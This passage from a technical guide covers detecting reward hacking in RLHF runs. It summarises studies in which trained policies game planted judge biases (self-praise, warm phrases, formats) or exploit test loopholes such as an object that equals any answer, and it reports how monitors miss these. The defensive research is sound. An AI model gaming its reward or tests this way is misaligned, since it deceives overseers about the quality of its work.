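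Known pairs become less informative as the policy changes. *Reward Auditor* (2025) criticises reward-model benchmarks for mainly measuring accuracy on fixed test sets that resemble the training data. Pairs chosen before a run have the same limitation, so the team should repeat the test during training on pairs of the policy's recent responses, ranked by people.

### What to log

At the start of training, KL should be zero, and the average score should match the one obtained by applying the same reward to the reference policy's responses outside the training program. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the average over 400 responses has a standard error of 0.05, so a difference of 0.3 is too large to be noise. Likely causes are a different prompt template, a score read at the wrong token or a changed normalisation.

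| What to log | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| raw score beside the value the optimiser receives | sign flips and rescaling between the two | errors inside the scorer |
| each component of the reward | a component with too much weight, or one that has stopped improving | errors within a component |
| scores of a fixed set of stored responses | changes to the scorer during the run | errors present from the start |
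| KL for each group of prompts | a large change on a small group | whether the change is good, and groups nobody thought of |

The first check is exact in GRPO, where the score and the advantage should have a correlation of 1 within each group of responses. A correlation of −1 means the sign has flipped between them. In PPO the correlation is looser, because the value model's predictions also affect the advantage.

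Rescoring stored responses is most useful when the scorer is an AI judge that another company hosts, because the company may update the model without the team noticing. If the judge is deterministic, the scores should never change. Otherwise, the average score should vary no more than the judge's randomness would explain.

Measuring KL by prompt group requires a fixed evaluation set, because training batches contain too few examples of rare groups. In the earlier example of a policy that starts accepting dangerous requests, KL on those requests rises by 1.61 nats. If KL on them is otherwise about 8 nats, the average over 200 such responses has a standard error of 0.28 nats, so the rise would be easy to detect.

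### A second scorer

The second scorer can be another reward model, a different AI judge or a fuller set of tests. Training must never use its scores. Anthropic's team split its preference data in half, trained the policy against a reward model built from one half, and checked the policy with a reward model built from the other.

The second scorer reveals more when its errors overlap less with the first scorer's. In the earlier example, each score was the response's quality plus an equally large random error, and at 8 nats the training score had gained 5.7 points, half of it from error. If the second scorer's errors are just as large and have a correlation of ρ with the first scorer's, its average score rises (1 + ρ)/2 times as much as the training score.

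| Correlation between the errors | Gain in training score | Gain in second score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

In the first row, the second score measures the improvement correctly but lags far behind the training score. A gap between the two therefore doesn't mean that quality is falling. A drop in the second score is much stronger evidence of that. In the last row, half the apparent improvement is error, even though the two scores almost agree.

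*Triage-PiEvo* (2026), a system for checking the results of automated scientific research, includes 48 test cases, out of 96, designed so that a model that predicts experimental results gives falsely high scores to unfamiliar inputs. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error, and neither does a second evaluator, because both evaluators learned from the same data. The false results fail only on a held-out test set. These evaluators predict scientific measurements, not text quality, but two reward models trained on the same preferences can share errors in the same way.

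A good second scorer differs from the first in its training data, its model family and, for rubric-based rewards, its criteria. If both scorers learned from the same swapped preference labels, both curves would rise while the policy got worse. A second scorer also becomes less reliable when teams use it to choose among many checkpoints or settings, because they will tend to pick one it overrates.

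### Reading samples

People can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. A simple routine is to generate responses to a fixed set of prompts at fixed training steps, then show readers early and late responses side by side without saying which is which. Reading the highest-scoring responses in each batch also helps, because exploits are most likely to appear there first.

Reading a sample of responses is less likely to catch rare faults. A random sample of fifty has a 92% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 5% of the model's responses, but only a 39% chance of including one that occurs in 1%. Readers also miss errors they can't recognise, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise well-written medical answer.

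### Patterns and the next test

The table assumes that the logged score comes from the scorer that training uses.

| Score | KL | Second score | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises, then levels off | rises | a sound run, or an error that both scorers share | people compare early and late responses |
| rises | rises | rises, then falls | overoptimization | people compare the latest checkpoint with the one where the second score peaked |
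| rises | rises | falls from the start | inversion inside the scorer | sign test |
| rises | rises | flat | a rewarded feature unrelated to quality, or a wrong weight | plot response length and each component |
| jumps | flat | flat | a few extreme scores, or a changed scorer | read the top responses and rescore the stored ones |
| falls | rises | falls | a sign flip after logging, or a learning rate that is too high | one-update test |
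| falls | rises | rises | a wrong sign in the log, or an inverted second scorer | sign test on both scorers |
| flat | near zero | flat | the same score for every response to a prompt | print all the scores in one group |
| flat | rises | flat | a random score, or noise from an untrained value model | score the same responses twice |
| rises | jumps, or drops to zero | rises | a changed reference or changed sampling settings | recompute KL against the original model |

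The first row is the hardest to interpret because it fits both a successful run and one in which both scorers are wrong in the same way. Only evidence from outside the two scorers can distinguish these cases.

A falling second score can also be a false alarm. If developers deliberately train the model to use a new answer format, a scorer trained on few examples of it may give it lower scores, even though people prefer it. The second score is best used to decide when to ask people, rather than to stop a run automatically.

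### Training against a judge with a known bias

Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge to build CHERRL, an environment that shows how such a run unfolds. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. An AI judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge looked for a single feature and added 0.5 points when it found it. The four features used were particular words, warm closing phrases, praise of the response itself, and a fixed three-part format.

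The team logged the first judge's score separately, so it could track a cleaner measure of quality alongside the reward the policy was trained on. To check this score, two team members graded responses from 24 sampled steps against the same rubrics. Their grades differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. The exceptions were warm phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, probably because the untrained model rarely produced those features there. In the six, the training reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The last column gives the VerInstruct policies' results on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, and the other policies' results on HealthBench.

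| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | warm phrases | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

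The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. All three exploiting policies on VerInstruct ended up worse than the model they started from. On HealthBench, only the self-praise policy ended up below the untrained model, but the other two lost most of the improvement they would have gained from training without a bias. On both datasets, the exploit that began last did the most damage, so a run that has looked sound for 400 steps may still go badly wrong.

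A general benchmark would have been a poor second scorer here. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the VerInstruct policy trained without a bias scored 8.5 and the self-praise policy scored 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge gives higher scores to some of the same features the policies learned to exploit.

The starting steps in the table depend on how the team defined them. Each is the first step at which the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature both passed their thresholds. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the results ranged from step 301 to step 443. The gap is 0.5 points times the share of responses that earned the bonus, so the starting step marks when the exploit became common. Quality may have started to fall earlier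 or later.

The timing seems to depend on how the planted feature relates to good work. During the first 60 steps, warm phrases on HealthBench were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, whereas the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful responses. Ordinary training towards better answers would therefore tend to suppress self-praise at first. Across the six runs, features more closely associated with success generally took hold sooner. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1 point also made the word exploit on HealthBench start at step 70 instead of step 133.

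### Finding the exploit from the responses

Wang and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could find these starting points without access to the clean score. Their detector is an agent that receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and training scores. It compares early and late responses, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, counts that feature at several steps, and narrows down where the count begins to rise. They compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with two simpler monitors. The monitors judged 16 evenly spaced steps separately, using three responses from each step and the model's reasoning. One monitor also received the training score.

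| Detector | Runs detected | Total error in the runs detected | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| purpose-built agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 120 steps | about $0.05 |
| Claude Code with four different models | 6 of 6 | 198–420 steps | $0.06–1.56 |
| step-by-step monitor without the score | 3 of 6 | 217 steps | $0.003 |
| step-by-step monitor with the score | 3 of 6 | 300 steps | $0.003 |

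Both monitors missed all three HealthBench exploits. A friendly closing line looks harmless in a single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in far more answers than before. Giving the monitors the training score didn't help, perhaps because a better answer should also score higher.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints isn't enough to date an exploit. In one development trial, an agent that did this dated the word exploit on VerInstruct to step 631, when the feature was everywhere, instead of step 116. Human auditors can do what the better agents did, which was to pick a suspicious feature, count it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read closely around the point where it rose.

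The results don't show how well the agent would work as a live alarm. It examined completed runs, so it could use late responses to learn what to look for in early ones. The team also scored the detectors only on the six runs with an exploit, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The agent sometimes dated an exploit correctly but described it wrongly. With a different underlying model, for example, it dated the self-praise exploit on HealthBench to within one step of the reference but called it a format template.

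The comparison includes no KL-based detector, and neither the paper nor its appendices plot the KL of these runs. We therefore don't know whether KL would have moved noticeably at any of the six starting points.

### Probing what the policy knows about the reward

Researchers have also looked for signals that appear before a policy starts exploiting its reward. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems whose incomplete tests had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same cheating solutions and asked whether each solved the problem, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without being correct. Two AI judges graded the answers. The probe score is the share of solutions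 for which the model did well on all three questions.

In the main experiment, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained cheating began near step 164. Cheating counted as sustained when it appeared in at least 25% of solutions at two consecutive evaluations. The probe score also helped predict later cheating beyond what the current cheating rate did. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, those with high probe scores were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores.

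The 40-step lead is less impressive when compared with results from the complete test suite. The share of solutions passing the suite peaked near step 100 and then fell from 0.49 to 0.12, so quality had stopped improving before the probe score reached the 0.35 threshold. A team that had such a suite and logged its results regularly might have noticed the trouble just as early. The researchers call the threshold descriptive, although they found the same order of events with nearby thresholds.

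The probe is more useful after someone fixes the reward. When the researchers switched a cheating model to the complete tests, its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its probe score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the faulty reward, sustained cheating returned in 22 steps. A clean score curve after the fix would not have indicated that the model could resume cheating so quickly.

The method requires a collection of known exploits, so it may not work for loopholes nobody has found. The evidence comes only from programming tasks, and Beigi and colleagues did not compare the probe score with KL.

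### Forecasts before training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict, before a run begins, when cheating will take over. Their simulator gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct solution, a cheating one and anything else. It learns from a few completed runs how these probabilities change when a solution to another problem is rewarded. It then simulates a new run many times and reports the point at which at least half the solutions are cheating.

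The team fitted the simulator on ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its prediction of the median starting step was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five actual runs of the same set-up. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one set-up, perhaps because none of its runs reached the threshold before training ended. Without that set-up, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%.

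The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. The method therefore saves computation when a team compares three or more set-ups, not counting the computation used to sample from the model before training. In actual runs, four problem orderings chosen with the simulator's help delayed the takeover by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orderings. The initial rate of cheating was a poor predictor of the takeover's timing, since a policy that cheated more before training could take much longer to reach the threshold.

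The simulator needs a detector that can label cheating solutions, and the new run must draw on the same set of problems. It helps a team choose a safer set-up, but the team still has to watch the run. Deng and colleagues trained with a KL penalty (beta 0.001 by default) but did not test KL as a predictor.

### Ensembles, latent outliers and stress tests

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies, by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, as finding that this reduces the exploitation of reward errors. The subtitle of Eisenstein's paper says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

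In the second-scorer example, quality accounts for half of the gain with one scorer. Averaging five scorers with independent errors raises that share to 83%, but only to 54% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Disagreement within the ensemble can also serve as a warning, though it doesn't reveal errors that all the members share. An ensemble requires running several reward models on every response, and training more if the team has only one. As Miao and colleagues describe them, the two studies concern prevention, so they don't show whether disagreement gives earlier warning than KL.

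Miao and colleagues instead look inside their reward model, which compresses each response into a short list of numbers and learns to keep only what helps predict human preferences. When a response exploits the reward, its numbers tend to be far from those of responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. The team measures this distance relative to the normal spread of the earlier responses, and flags a response if fewer than 1% of responses from the earlier policy would be that far away. The warning signal is the share of flagged responses, which should start at about 1% if the team's statistical assumptions hold, and rise as exploitation spreads.

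Miao and colleagues found the outliers with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to decide which responses were exploits. *InfoRM* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the method, reported a sudden change in a related measure when the outliers appeared. It also found that the measure doesn't work with ordinary reward models, because they don't separate exploits clearly enough. A team would therefore need to train a reward model of this kind, though it could use that model just for monitoring and train on another reward.

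Like KL, this signal measures distance from the earlier policy, but it shouldn't register changes of wording that don't affect preferences. Neither measure shows whether an unfamiliar response is better or worse. Miao and colleagues criticise KL penalties for restricting the policy too much, but that argument is about training and doesn't establish which measure gives better warning of drift.

Evaluator stress tests change a response in a known way and observe the score, as *MAWILE* does. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) first took a different approach in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, building six automatic detectors for games, simulated robots and similar tasks. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors found 81.7% of the exploits, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The detectors added less than 5% to the computation. The researchers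 later revised and renamed the paper to focus on stress tests and include language models.

The 2025 results transfer poorly to language-model training because two of the six detectors compare the training reward with the true objective. A game can supply that objective directly, but a language-model team would first need a reliable second scorer. One of these two detectors uses a KL divergence to compare ratios of training reward to true reward, not to measure distance from a reference policy. The team compared its detectors with three general anomaly-detection methods, but not with the policy's KL.

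A team that had saved the checkpoints from runs like these could make the comparison with KL without new training. It could compute each checkpoint's KL from the original model, then check whether the curve changed before the exploit spread and whether runs without an exploit showed no similar change.
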